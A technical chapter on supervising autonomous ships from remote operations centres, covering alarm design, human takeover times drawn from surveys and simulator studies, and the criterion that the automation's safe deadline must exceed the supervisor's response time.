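The system should have primary responsibility for raising the alarm about any condition that has a written limit and a working measurement. These conditions include wind, waves, the number of detected vessels, the end of a sheltered leg and the failure of a radar. Watching such values for hours is a poor use of a person, who will also do it less well than the system. The system should also report when it can't measure something that its ODD depends on.

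A separate device has to detect when the alarm itself has failed. The ship can send a short signal every few seconds to confirm that the monitor is running, and a computer in the ROC can sound an alarm when the signals stop, which also happens if the radio link is lost. This keeps the supervisor from taking a failed monitor's silence as a sign that all is well, though it can't show that the monitor's judgements are correct.

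The supervisor can reasonably be asked to answer alarms and to check at set times whether the picture makes sense. People are much better at making a short check before each leg than at keeping watch for eight hours. An officer who knows the coast might find it odd that the radar shows no boats on a good evening for fishing. The monitor may have no rule for detecting such an absence.

For difficult legs, the owner can ask for continuous watching, but only for limited periods and with one ship per person. If half an hour is about as long as a person can effectively watch an uneventful screen, a two-hour passage needs either changes of watch or enough active work to keep the supervisor involved. An owner who can't provide this should not rely on the supervisor as a second detector on that leg.

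Neither the system nor the supervisor can be expected to detect some exits from the operating limits in time. While the island hid the fishing boats from the ship's radar, even a supervisor watching the screen closely would have seen an empty fjord. The route planner was the last person with a realistic chance to deal with the problem.

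## How long a supervisor needs to take over

Porathe, a human-factors researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, asks in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023) whether designers should give a remote operator "six seconds or six minutes" to respond to a request to intervene. Porathe thinks there is no precise answer, because the time needed depends on how complicated the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. Porathe's rough guess is seconds for an officer already following an encounter from the bridge, and minutes for someone in a remote operations centre who has been busy with another ship.

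Few measurements are available of how long a supervisor needs to take over. Ships' masters say they need about three minutes when an officer calls them to the bridge in an emergency. Operators already sitting at a console can press the takeover button for a small simulated ferry within 60 seconds, but often not within 20, and pressing the button is only part of taking over.

### The steps of a takeover

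The supervisor has to notice the alarm, reach the controls, rebuild situation awareness, decide what to do, and act. If these steps follow one another, the total time is

T = t(notice) + t(reach) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act)

The table gives invented times for the example ship on the evening with the fishing boats. It compares the supervisor who is berthing another ship with one sitting idle at the right console.

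| Step | Berthing another ship | Idle at the console |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the alarm | 10 s | 5 s |
| Reach the controls | 180 s, to pass the berthing to a colleague | 5 s |
| Rebuild situation awareness | 90 s | 90 s |
| Decide | 30 s | 30 s |
| Act, until the ship has clearly changed course | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 6 min 10 s | 3 min 10 s |

At 12 knots, the ship covers about 1.2 nautical miles in the longer takeover time and 0.6 in the shorter one. Nearly all the extra time is due to the other ship, which the supervisor can't leave while it is partway into its berth.

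Rødseth and colleagues define the maximum response time (T_MR) as the longest time the supervisor needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. T_MR does not include the time the ship takes to respond, so designers have to allow for that separately.

A supervisor can also miss the alarm. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype shore centre for MUNIN, a European Union project on unmanned bulk carriers. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer took turns in different roles over two days. The operator monitored six simulated ships, each with a dashboard of nine coloured flags, making 54 flags in total. One operator missed an alarm while concentrating on other tasks. A participant said that without sound on the alarms, "we probably would miss it".

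A takeover can involve calling in other people and moving to another room. In the MUNIN design, the operator could change a ship's course and speed from the workstation, but more serious cases needed the captain, who was legally responsible for the ships. The operator asked a shift manager for help, the shift manager called the captain, and the operator briefed the captain. For precise manoeuvres, the operator and captain were then meant to go to a separate room with a joystick and a projected chart. This arrangement puts an experienced person in charge, but the captain starts with no knowledge of the situation and has to learn what the operator already knows.

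To rebuild situation awareness, the supervisor of the example ship first has to see that there are seven boats and where they are. The supervisor then has to recognise that two are trawling and foresee that those two will probably hold their course while the other five scatter. A supervisor can locate the boats in a few seconds and still misjudge how soon the ship will be among them. One participant in the MUNIN trial described things happening fast without having "the sense of the urgency".

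Acting is sometimes the slowest step of a takeover. On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky, with 1,373 people aboard, lost all propulsion in a storm off the Norwegian coast after its automation shut down the diesel generators because of low oil levels. According to Porathe, the engine crew needed about half an hour to start restoring power, and at the worst point the ship was ten minutes from running aground. The crew were on board, close to the machinery, and knew at once that the engines had stopped.

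The steps also don't always come in this order. An operator can press the takeover button before working out what is going on. The takeover then looks fast in the log, even though the person in control doesn't yet understand the traffic. It is therefore important to check which event a study used to mark the end of its "takeover time".

### Crew called to the bridge

The best figures on how long crew resting on board need to take over come from conventional ships. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary ship is already somewhat autonomous from a sleeping master's point of view, because a junior officer runs it until something happens that the officer can't or shouldn't handle alone. The master then has to reach the bridge, understand a situation that someone else has been watching, and take control. A ship with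 a periodically unattended bridge would make similar demands on its crew.

Wróbel and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 master mariners completed it. Thirty-eight had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers. The researchers asked how long they needed to get there and gain enough situation awareness to make decisions. They also asked about the time budget, meaning the time available to the mariners, in the most recent and the most stressful case they could remember.

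| Kind of call | Average time needed | Average time budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | – |
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 min | – |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful case | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

On these averages, the masters had about five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases. They responded no faster in those cases than in the most recent ones, although they had about two minutes less. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters treat every emergency call alike, going to the bridge as quickly as they can and judging the urgency there, because explaining everything over the phone would take too long. If so, a more alarming message wouldn't save much time, because the master would already be hurrying.

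More experienced masters didn't say they needed less time either. The correlation between their experience and the time they said they needed was −0.007.

Some of the times given were much longer than the averages, up to 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and eight of these nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship travels 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

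Although masters are usually the most experienced navigators aboard, they most often gave collision avoidance as the reason for their most stressful call from an officer. Wróbel and colleagues think the officers may have called too late. Automation can also call too late, and a crew member who arrives in three minutes can't make up for the delay.

The crew of an automated ship may also be slower than these masters, because the masters had an officer on the bridge to brief them. In 37 of the most stressful cases, the respondents rated both the officer's handover and the messages from the bridge equipment.

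| Source of information | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handover by the officer on watch | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Alarms and messages from bridge equipment | 18 | 8 | 11 |

An officer can tell the master that the ship to port hasn't answered the radio, or that the steering has felt odd since midnight. The crew of an unattended bridge would have to rely on bridge alarms, which generally can't convey such details. The officer also keeps steering while the master looks around, whereas automation that has left its operating limits may not be able to keep steering safely.

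On the example ship, the two crew members may not be qualified to navigate. Waking them could help with a fire or a failed pump, but the three-minute figure can't be used to estimate how soon they could steer through seven fishing boats.

Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that 47 volunteers can't represent the world's masters and that people misremember. Few masters would have timed their own response, and the time budgets are even less certain, because a master who avoided a collision has to guess when it would otherwise have happened. The survey also combines the time spent walking to the bridge with the time spent understanding the situation. An ROC operator doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but the answers don't show whether that saves 30 seconds or two minutes.

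The averages also do not separate masters who were asleep from those who were awake. People who wake from deep sleep think more slowly for some minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. Designers who want to let the whole crew sleep need the figure for sleeping masters, which is probably higher than 2.9 minutes.

### Operators at a console

Wróbel and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a supervisor who is already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more to take over. An experiment at NTNU tested two time limits in this range. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the general results, and *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) examines the collision data in detail.

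The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. They supervised simulated copies of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre research ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. The researchers varied five things:

- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
- whether the participant had been monitoring for 5 or 30 minutes before the incident
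- whether there were one or three ferries to supervise
- whether the participant had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision
- whether decision support was available

In the collision scenario, the ferry detected a boat and correctly stopped to let it pass. But this left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which was coming along the canal at about 5 knots and would hit the ferry unless the operator acted. The second boat started about 50 metres away in trials that gave the operator 20 seconds to act, and about 150 metres away in trials that gave 60. In some trials a message on the screen asked the operator to take over, while in others the operator had to notice the danger unprompted.

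Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely if the operator switched the ferry to manual control before the collision.

| Ferries and traffic | Warning message | Timely with 20 s | Timely with 60 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ferry, fewer than 10 boats | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, fewer than 10 boats | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats | No | 0% | 100% |

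Everyone switched to manual in time when they had 60 seconds. With 20 seconds, most people managed it if they had a warning or only one ferry to watch, but nobody did with no warning and more than one ferry.

Cheng and colleagues also calculated a p-value for each factor, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. The p-value was below 0.0001 for available time, 0.007 for the warning and 0.035 for the number of ferries and boats. It was 0.16 for monitoring time and 0.99 for experience, so the experiment gave no good evidence that either changed how soon people took over.

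The percentages are rough. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each combination had only a few trials, so one person reacting a second later could have changed a result considerably. A result of 100% doesn't mean that 60 seconds is always enough, because even 32 successes out of 32 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%.

Switching to manual is also a lenient definition of taking over, so Cheng and colleagues checked how far away the two boats were at that moment. They counted the takeover as adequate if both boats were farther from the ferry than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, about 15 metres. According to their statistical model, takeovers were both timely and adequate in about 69% of cases with 60 seconds and in only 20% with 20 seconds. Everyone who had 60 seconds switched in time, so the remaining takeovers in that group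 failed because at least one boat was already within that distance.

After taking over, the operators still had to steer. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took over, and three more ended in one afterwards. Cheng and colleagues rated the steering as adequate only if the operator kept a good distance from both boats and had a plan. The probability of this in the model is 12%. The standard is strict, and most of the remaining cases ended without a collision. Still, the owner of a real ferry who knew only the takeover times would think the operators were much better than they were.

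These times leave out most of the first two steps, because participants had to keep watching the screens, could see and hear the request, and had the control panel within reach. An operator who is on the phone or across the room would need longer.

The results also don't apply directly to cargo ships. An 8.4-metre ferry moving at 3 knots can stop almost at once, while a loaded container ship may travel several of its own lengths after the operator orders a change. Cheng and colleagues state that other vessels and waterways need different time limits. They conclude only that people probably need more than 20 seconds to regain situation awareness, which is believable.

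### Watching several ships

Veitch and colleagues found that supervising three ferries instead of one reduced performance. To help, an operator with three ferries has to work out which one is in trouble, switch the main view to it, and check that the other two can wait. An operator with one ferry doesn't lose time on these steps.

However, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the number of ferries. Cheng and colleagues report that operators with three ferries also had 15 boats in the canal, while operators with one had fewer than ten. Heavier traffic would slow people down even if they had only one ferry. A cleaner experiment would also test three ferries in light traffic and one ferry in heavy traffic.

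The MUNIN project envisaged six ships per operator, but on the open ocean with very few other vessels. Porathe expects the number to fall in complex waters, probably to one ship per operator during mooring. A single limit on the number of ships would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly an operator can respond. Three ships in mid-ocean might be easier to take over than one ship leaving Trondheim, at least until two of them raise alarms at the same time. In the NTNU collision scenario, the danger to a ferry came from the traffic around it. The experiment didn't examine how long the second of two ships in trouble has to wait, although that wait could easily be longer than the rest of the takeover.

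### Boredom and lost skill

Monitoring time had less effect than research on vigilance might suggest. Veitch and colleagues found that people who had monitored for 30 minutes were more bored, but performed only slightly differently. In an earlier version of the paper, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (2023), Veitch, Alsos and Cheng reported that monitoring time mattered when combined with time pressure.

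In some of the data, operators even did better after monitoring for longer. Among those who took over in the trials with 60 seconds, 33% kept a good distance from both boats after half an hour of monitoring, compared with 25% after five minutes. With 20 seconds, the figures were 50% and 0%. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that boredom reduces awareness. With so few trials, these differences may well be chance, and the 20-second figures exclude everyone who had already collided, so the experiment doesn't settle whether boredom slows a takeover.

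The experiment is also a mild test of boredom, because participants knew they were in an experiment and could guess that something would happen. A supervisor on a night shift may have watched uneventful screens for six hours, after a month of uneventful shifts. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert, an idea from research on automated cars. The activity has to be easy to drop, though. Berthing another ship keeps a supervisor alert, but it adds three minutes to the takeover on the evening with the fishing boats.

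Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall, according to the published paper, although the earlier version reported an advantage for gamers in some combinations of conditions. This doesn't mean that an ROC can do without mariners, because the task was to steer a tiny, responsive ferry away from two boats with a joystick, a skill gamers practise. It required little knowledge of how a large ship turns, or of what the officer on another ship is likely to do under the collision regulations.

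The navigators were also still working on ferries along the Norwegian coast, so their skills were fresh. It is harder to predict how well an officer in an ROC would take over after five years ashore with hardly any ship handling. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and that an operator needs more skill than usual when automation fails, because something is already wrong.

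*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) connects this argument to the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot, who struggled to make sense of the displays. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The crew still had more time than the masters in Wróbel's survey said they needed to take over a ship. Critics blamed a loss of basic flying skill, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the confusing displays.

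Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer fully by hand. It may be safer to let them set a heading and speed, or drag points on the planned route, while the automation controls the rudder and engines. Porathe gives the example of avoiding a group of fishing boats. Steering this way would shorten the last two steps for the example ship, since the supervisor could move the route to the other side of the fjord with a mouse. It works only if the automation can still follow a route, which is likely when the only problem is heavy traffic.

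### The missing feel of the ship

An officer on the bridge notices much about the ship without looking at an instrument. The officer feels the deck tilt in a turn and the hull slam into steep waves, and hears the engines change pitch. Researchers call the skill of combining such impressions "ship sense". An officer coming from the cabin has already been feeling the ship's motion on the way up to the bridge.

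An ROC operator gets none of these physical cues unless sensors and displays supply them. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Lynch (2025) argues that the lack of cues makes decisions harder and leaves operators more dependent on the technology. The mariners in the MUNIN trial also complained of this lack. One said, "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines", and asked for cameras and sound from the ship to check what the displays showed.

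This need to verify probably slows operators down as well as making them less comfortable. If the display gives the wave height as 1.9 metres, an operator ashore may have to compare the rolling, speed and engine load before deciding whether a sharp turn is safe, whereas an officer on board immediately feels whether the ship is labouring. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, which describes a six-participant trial with simulated unmanned cargo ships, finds that such perceptual limits can remain even when designers build the system from components they assume to be reliable.

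Workstation design can restore some of the missing information. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes work at NTNU on a remote workstation with a panoramic view, spatial audio and other sensory feedback. The study found that these features, together with intuitive controls, substantially improved operators' situation awareness and reduced their mental workload. An operator who already has a good picture of a ship should need less time after an alarm. But the benefit applies mainly to the ship on the panoramic screen, because an operator supervising three ships can't be surrounded by views of all of them at once, and hearing all three engine rooms together would help little.

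### Displays built for a sudden takeover

Ordinary navigation displays suit someone who has been following events. An operator who joins partway through needs a different selection of information, so Porathe has proposed a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display". It opens automatically with the alarm and should let the operator grasp the situation at a glance, see the automation's planned action, and overrule it easily. The display covers decisions for the next one to ten minutes, and Porathe leaves split-second decisions to the automation.

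Porathe's later paper describes an example screen. A coloured border shows how serious the alert is, and an icon shows the type of problem and the direction of the other ship. The screen also gives the weather and visibility, since these affect which collision rules apply. A shrinking pie chart shows how long the operator has before the automation carries out its own manoeuvre.

For the example ship, the screen might show that seven boats are one nautical mile ahead, that the traffic limit is five, and that the ship will slow to 4 knots in 40 seconds. It could draw the planned track and two alternatives on the chart. The supervisor could accept the plan by doing nothing, or click on another track. This could save much of the 90 seconds that the invented timetable allows for rebuilding situation awareness, because the supervisor would not have to open the radar, the chart and the cameras one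 after another.

A good display should also make the consequences of an alarm clear. On the morning of the Viking Sky accident, the ship's generators set off 18 low-oil-level alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. Porathe presumes that the crew didn't realise these alarms could be followed by a sudden shutdown. A message that the automation might stop the engines, with an option to defer this until the ship reached sheltered water, would have been far more informative than another oil alarm.

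The weakness of the idea is that the automation has to diagnose the problem before it can choose what to show. If it mistakes a fishing net for a small boat, the screen directs the operator's attention to the wrong thing, and the operator may lose more time than with the ordinary displays. If it detects no problem, the screen never opens. Porathe recognises both difficulties. The 2021 proposal was desk research, without interviews or user tests, so the time saved in the example is a guess.

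Operators in the NTNU experiment performed worse without support, which is some evidence that support helps. But Cheng and colleagues describe the support in the collision scenario as a message asking the operator to take over, so the experiment is good evidence for warning people and much weaker evidence for the richer displays Porathe has in mind.

Explaining the automation's intentions could shorten the decision step in particular. If the screen shows that the ship plans to turn to starboard because a boat is crossing from that side, the operator only has to judge whether the turn is sensible. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on automated ships and finds that unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies. It proposes displays that estimate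 the operator's mental state and adjust the amount of explanation to it.

The adjustment matters because people need time to read explanations. At 240 words a minute, a 50-word explanation takes about 12 seconds, more than half of the shorter time limit in the NTNU experiment. A line on a chart is quicker to read. The automation's full reasoning is more useful before an alarm, when the supervisor has time to learn how the automation usually behaves, and afterwards, when the supervisor wants to know why the ship turned.

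When the radio link breaks, the operator's knowledge goes out of date even if they never look away. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore with the same data. If the link fails, the copy continues to predict what the ship is doing, so the operator doesn't have to start from nothing when contact returns. This works for short interruptions, but after some minutes other vessels will have done things the copy couldn't predict, and an operator who trusts the simulated picture may be worse off than one with no picture at all.

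### From an average to a maximum

T_MR is the longest time a supervisor needs, but surveys and experiments mostly provide averages. If T_MR were set to the average of 2.9 minutes, a large share of the crew would regularly arrive late. The longest answer in the survey, 10 minutes, is a better starting point, but it isn't a true maximum, because even if 47 randomly chosen masters all need 10 minutes or less, up to about 6% of all masters could need longer, at 95% confidence. Wróbel and colleagues' respondents were volunteers, so even this estimate is optimistic.

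Designers who instead build a maximum from the separate steps should expect slow steps to come together, because fatigue makes people slower at noticing, understanding and deciding. Suppose the time to reach the controls and the time to understand the situation each have a standard deviation of one minute. Their total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 minutes if they vary independently, but two minutes if they are perfectly correlated.

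Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels" to make takeover time more predictable. Each level specifies a maximum response time, which determines how much notice the automation must give. The ROC schedules operators for different levels during a shift. An operator at a high level might sit at the console with one ship, while an operator at a low level does other work nearby. The scheme is useful only if the specified times are accurate, and a tired operator may take longer than their scheduled level allows.

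An ROC could measure its own takeover times with unannounced drills, recording when the operator acknowledges the alarm, opens the right display and gives a first sensible order. A correct answer to a simple question, such as which boat is the most dangerous, would be better evidence of understanding than a button press. Six operators doing one drill each per week would produce 312 results a year. If none exceeded five minutes, the centre could be reasonably confident that at least 99% of takeovers under similar conditions would take no longer than that.

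However, drills wouldn't match real conditions closely enough, because no responsible manager would run one while the operator was berthing another ship, handling a real fire or already dealing with two alarms. Takeovers take longest at those moments, so the drills would leave out the cases that determine T_MR. A simulator can include such cases safely, with two ships in trouble at once and a colleague who doesn't answer the phone, although the operator will know that nobody is in danger.

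## When the supervisor's task becomes impossible

However quickly a supervisor responds, the response is useful only if the automation can keep the ship safe until then. Rødseth and colleagues therefore compare the response deadline (T_DL), the shortest time for which it can do so, with the supervisor's maximum response time (T_MR). Supervision is safe only when

T_DL > T_MR

If the automation can hold out for eight minutes, the arrangement works when the supervisor never needs more than three minutes to respond, but not when the supervisor may need ten. A quick response might still arrive in time, but whoever approves the ship can't count on that.

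### Impossible combinations

Rødseth and colleagues use the two times to define four degrees of automation and four degrees of human control. The table applies their definitions to all sixteen combinations.

| Degree of automation | Person continuously in control (T_MR near 0) | Person doing other work (T_MR over about 1 min) | Person available but away (T_MR over about 20 min) | Nobody (T_MR infinite) |
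| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (T_DL = 0) | Possible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Partial (T_DL above 0, but unknown) | Possible | Only short absences, at the operator's own judgement | Impossible | Impossible |
| Constrained (T_DL calculated) | Possible | Possible if T_DL > T_MR | Possible if T_DL > T_MR | Impossible |
| Full (T_DL infinite) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

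In the impossible combinations, the automation can't cope alone for as long as the person is away. Under partial automation, an officer on a quiet fjord might reasonably step away for a minute, but couldn't plan to sleep through the night without knowing when they would have to be back.

The supervisor's task can become impossible while all the ship's equipment works as designed. T_DL falls when traffic gets heavier, and T_MR rises when the supervisor starts berthing another ship, even if nothing has changed around the first. An approval that lists only the ship's degree of automation therefore leaves out how quickly the supervisor can respond, which also determines whether the arrangement is safe.

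The times in the column headings are rough, and the same group of researchers has published quite different figures. Rødseth and colleagues allow 20 minutes for a sleeping crew to reach the controls, while Fjørtoft and Rødseth give less than 10 minutes for an operator who may be asleep. Fjørtoft and Rødseth give less than two minutes for an operator in a remote operations centre (ROC). Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, think less than one minute is "very likely". They rely partly on car experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, although a driver only has to look up at the road.

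Bainbridge gives a much longer time from industry, where operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A ship on a quiet leg is probably easier to understand than a chemical plant, but an owner who can choose freely among these figures can make almost any deadline look sufficient.

### Calling before the limit

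An alarm at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) comes too late for an operator who needs time to respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore define a smaller region inside the ODD, the constrained autonomy domain, where the automation can alert the operator early enough for a safe takeover. In the rest of the ODD, the automation can control the ship, but a person has to pay continuous attention. Outside the ODD, a person has to be in control.

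The size of the inner region depends on the supervisor as well as the software. Suppose the example ship is 15 minutes from the end of a sheltered leg, where its ODD ends. A supervisor who needs three minutes to take over can still do other work for almost 12 minutes. A crew who need 20 minutes should already be on their way to the bridge.

Constrained autonomy works only if the automation can calculate its deadline. Learned components make this difficult because nobody can define in advance where a deep-learning system's abilities end, as Rødseth points out in a paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). He suggests imposing limits from outside, such as a maximum number of nearby ships, and leaving rare cases to a person. He also expected this to make the supervisor's job easier, but neither he nor his team had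 tested that.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth offer two options for situations where nobody knows whether the automation will find a solution. Designers can give the automation a fixed time to try before it has to call the supervisor, or they can put a person in charge from the start. Both options are safe in principle, but they reduce the savings that made the automation attractive.

### The shortest deadline on the ship

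Each function of a ship can have a different deadline. The automation may be able to avoid other ships for half an hour when the engine has only ten minutes before it overheats. Rødseth and colleagues take the shortest:

T_DL = min(T_DL,1, T_DL,2, …, T_DL,n)

where T_DL,1 is the deadline of the first function in the ship's present state, and so on for all n functions. An owner who quotes only the navigation deadline may therefore be quoting the wrong number.

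Different functions may also need different people, and then checking only the shortest deadline can miss a problem. Suppose navigation has a deadline of eight minutes and a supervisor who needs three to respond. A cooling fault has a deadline of 15 minutes, but the engineer is asleep and needs 20. The ship appears safe because the supervisor can meet the shortest deadline, but the engineer would respond to the cooling fault too late. The designers have to compare the deadline for each function with the response time of the person who would deal with it.

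One function can also fail in several ways. Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe each as a path through a series of states that ends in a fallback state, such as holding position. They add up how long the ship can stay in each state and use the shortest path:

T_DL = min over all paths p of (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ)

If dense traffic would take six minutes to build up and two more to become dangerous, that path to danger takes eight minutes. If a radar failure would leave the ship with only four minutes, the deadline is four minutes, even while the radar works. The method can include only paths somebody has thought of, so overlooking a failure can make the deadline look longer than it is.

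Any delay in the alarm comes off the time the supervisor gets:

usable time = T_DL − alarm delay

Here T_DL runs from the moment the problem becomes detectable. If the monitor waits two minutes to rule out a false alarm, an eight-minute deadline leaves the supervisor six minutes. Designers who reduce false alarms in this way have to show that the remaining time is enough for the supervisor.

Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, include both times in an example of the conditions for different operating states. For normal operation, the response time (T_MR) has to be below 20 seconds and the deadline (T_DL) below 30. After a first warning, the limits are 15 and 25 seconds. The values are only illustrative, but a safe deadline needs a minimum rather than a maximum, and it has to exceed the response time. A response time of 19 seconds and a deadline of 10 would satisfy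 both conditions for normal operation, although the supervisor would be nine seconds late.

### Two ships on a collision course

Suppose that two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, so the distance between them shrinks by 30 nautical miles an hour, or half a mile a minute. The automated ship has to begin its last safe manoeuvre when they are 2 nautical miles apart. This distance already allows for the time the ship takes to turn. The supervisor then has

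T_DL = (distance at the alarm − 2) / 0.5 minutes

| Distance at the alarm | Time left | Who could respond in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 nautical miles | 1 minute | Perhaps a person already at the console |
| 6 nautical miles | 8 minutes | A person who needs 3 minutes, but not one who needs 10 |
| 7.5 nautical miles | 11 minutes | A person who needs 10 minutes |
| 12.5 nautical miles | 21 minutes | A crew who need 20 minutes |

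An alarm at 6 miles therefore gives an awake master on board, or an ROC operator who isn't busy, a reasonable chance. An alarm at 2.5 miles helps only someone who is looking at the right screen and perhaps already has an idea of what is wrong.

Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. The calculation supports this for encounters between large ships, which radar can often detect beyond 12.5 miles, but a small wooden boat among waves may not show up until it is much closer. Early alarms will also call the supervisor unnecessarily many times, because most ships that seem to be on a collision course at 12.5 miles will change course or pass clear without anyone's help.

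The same calculation applies to the fishing boats. They come out from behind the island 1 nautical mile ahead of the example ship, and the two sides close at 24 knots, or 0.4 miles a minute. If the last safe manoeuvre is at 0.4 miles, the deadline is

(1 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.5 minutes

In the invented timetable for this evening, the supervisor is berthing another ship and needs 5 minutes 10 seconds to be ready to act. An idle supervisor at the right console would need 2 minutes 10 seconds. Both would be too late, so the berthing made the failure worse but didn't cause it.

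The task was already impossible before the alarm sounded. A deadline has to account for whatever could happen next, and boats could have come out from behind the island at any time. The ship's true deadline was therefore one and a half minutes for as long as it was that close to the hidden water, even while the screen showed an empty fjord. Software that calculated the deadline only from the boats it could detect would have given a much longer, falsely reassuring figure.

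If the ship had slowed to 4 knots before it reached the island, the closing speed would have been 16 knots. The deadline would have been 2 minutes 15 seconds, five seconds more than the idle supervisor needed. That meets the criterion, but the times are estimates, so a five-second margin is too small to be meaningful.

### Why averages mislead

In their most stressful calls to the bridge, the masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues had about eight minutes on average and needed about three. We can't tell from these two averages how often a response comes too late, even though the margin between them looks comfortable.

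Suppose that 80 of 100 responses take two minutes and the other 20 take seven, for an average of three minutes. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 deadlines are nine minutes and the other 20 are four, for an average of eight. A response is late only when it takes seven minutes and its deadline is four.

| How slow responses and short deadlines combine | Late responses per 100 calls |
| --- | --- |
| They never coincide | 0 |
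| They coincide by chance | 4 |
| They always coincide | 20 |

The averages are the same in every row. At sea, short deadlines and slow supervisor responses are likely to coincide fairly often. Heavy rain, for example, shortens the deadline by reducing the distance at which the ship detects other vessels, and slows the supervisor down by making the camera pictures harder to interpret.

All three arrangements would fail Rødseth and colleagues' criterion, because the longest response takes seven minutes and the shortest deadline is four. This is strict, since no response is late in the first row. But the criterion compares the response time and deadline in the same situation, so an owner who could show that the supervisor always responds within two minutes when the deadline is short could satisfy it by treating those situations separately. Without such evidence, it is sensible to reject all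 three.

Surveys of past emergencies also tend to make the average deadline look more favourable than it is, because a master whose ship sank after a late call is less likely to be at sea, or to fill in a questionnaire, than one whose ship escaped.

### Several ships and one supervisor

Suppose one supervisor's console serves ten ships, each ship calls once a day at a random time, and each call takes 15 minutes. While the supervisor helps one ship, any of the other nine may call. The probability that at least one does is

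P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1)λs)

where n is the number of ships, λ is the number of calls per ship per hour, and s is the length of a call in hours. For ten ships, this gives 1 − e^(−9 × 1/24 × 0.25), or about 9%.

| Ships | Interventions during which another ship calls | How often this happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2% | About once every 16 days |
| 6 | 5% | About once every 3 days |
| 10 | 9% | Almost once a day |

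When a supervisor goes from three ships to ten, calls roughly triple, but interrupted interventions become about 14 times as frequent, because there are more interventions and more ships that can interrupt each one.

An interruption matters only if the second ship can't wait. If its call arrives at a random point in a 15-minute intervention, 7.5 minutes remain on average. If the supervisor finishes that intervention first and then needs three minutes for the second ship, they will miss an eight-minute deadline in two cases out of three. With ten ships, this would happen about four times a week. The supervisor could switch to the second ship immediately, but that would leave the first without the help it needs.

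A second person can make interruptions much less likely. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume a control room with a back office that takes over complicated cases. If the operator can pass on a difficult case after two minutes, s falls from 15 minutes to two, and the probability of an interruption falls almost in proportion. This works as long as the back office is free.

The calculation assumes that calls are independent, but a storm can cause trouble on several ships at once. If bad weather makes each ship call once every two hours instead of once a day, the probability of an interruption rises to about 22% with three ships and 68% with ten. Ten ships would also generate 150 minutes of work every two hours, which is more than one person can do even without a break.

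Even these figures understate the problem, because they assume that calls arrive at random times during the storm. If the ships have the same wind limit and sail in the same area, they may all reach it within a few minutes. If each call takes 15 minutes, the third of three ships waits half an hour, and the last of ten waits two and a quarter hours. All the deadlines discussed so far are much shorter.

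The cruise ship Viking Sky had the same weakness within a single engine room. A ship carries several generators so that the others can keep running if one fails, but the oil was low in all four of Viking Sky's generators, and the storm made it slosh about. Porathe writes that nobody had expected all four to stop at the same time.

WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly's remote operations centre (ROC) supervised three ships, Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese, simultaneously for the first time. All three work in south-eastern Norway, where a single storm can easily reach them all.

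An owner with a larger fleet could give each supervisor ships in different seas, so that a storm affects only one of that supervisor's ships. The supervisor would then know each coast less well, and the arrangement would not protect against a shared software fault or the loss of a satellite that serves all the ships.

### When more time would not help

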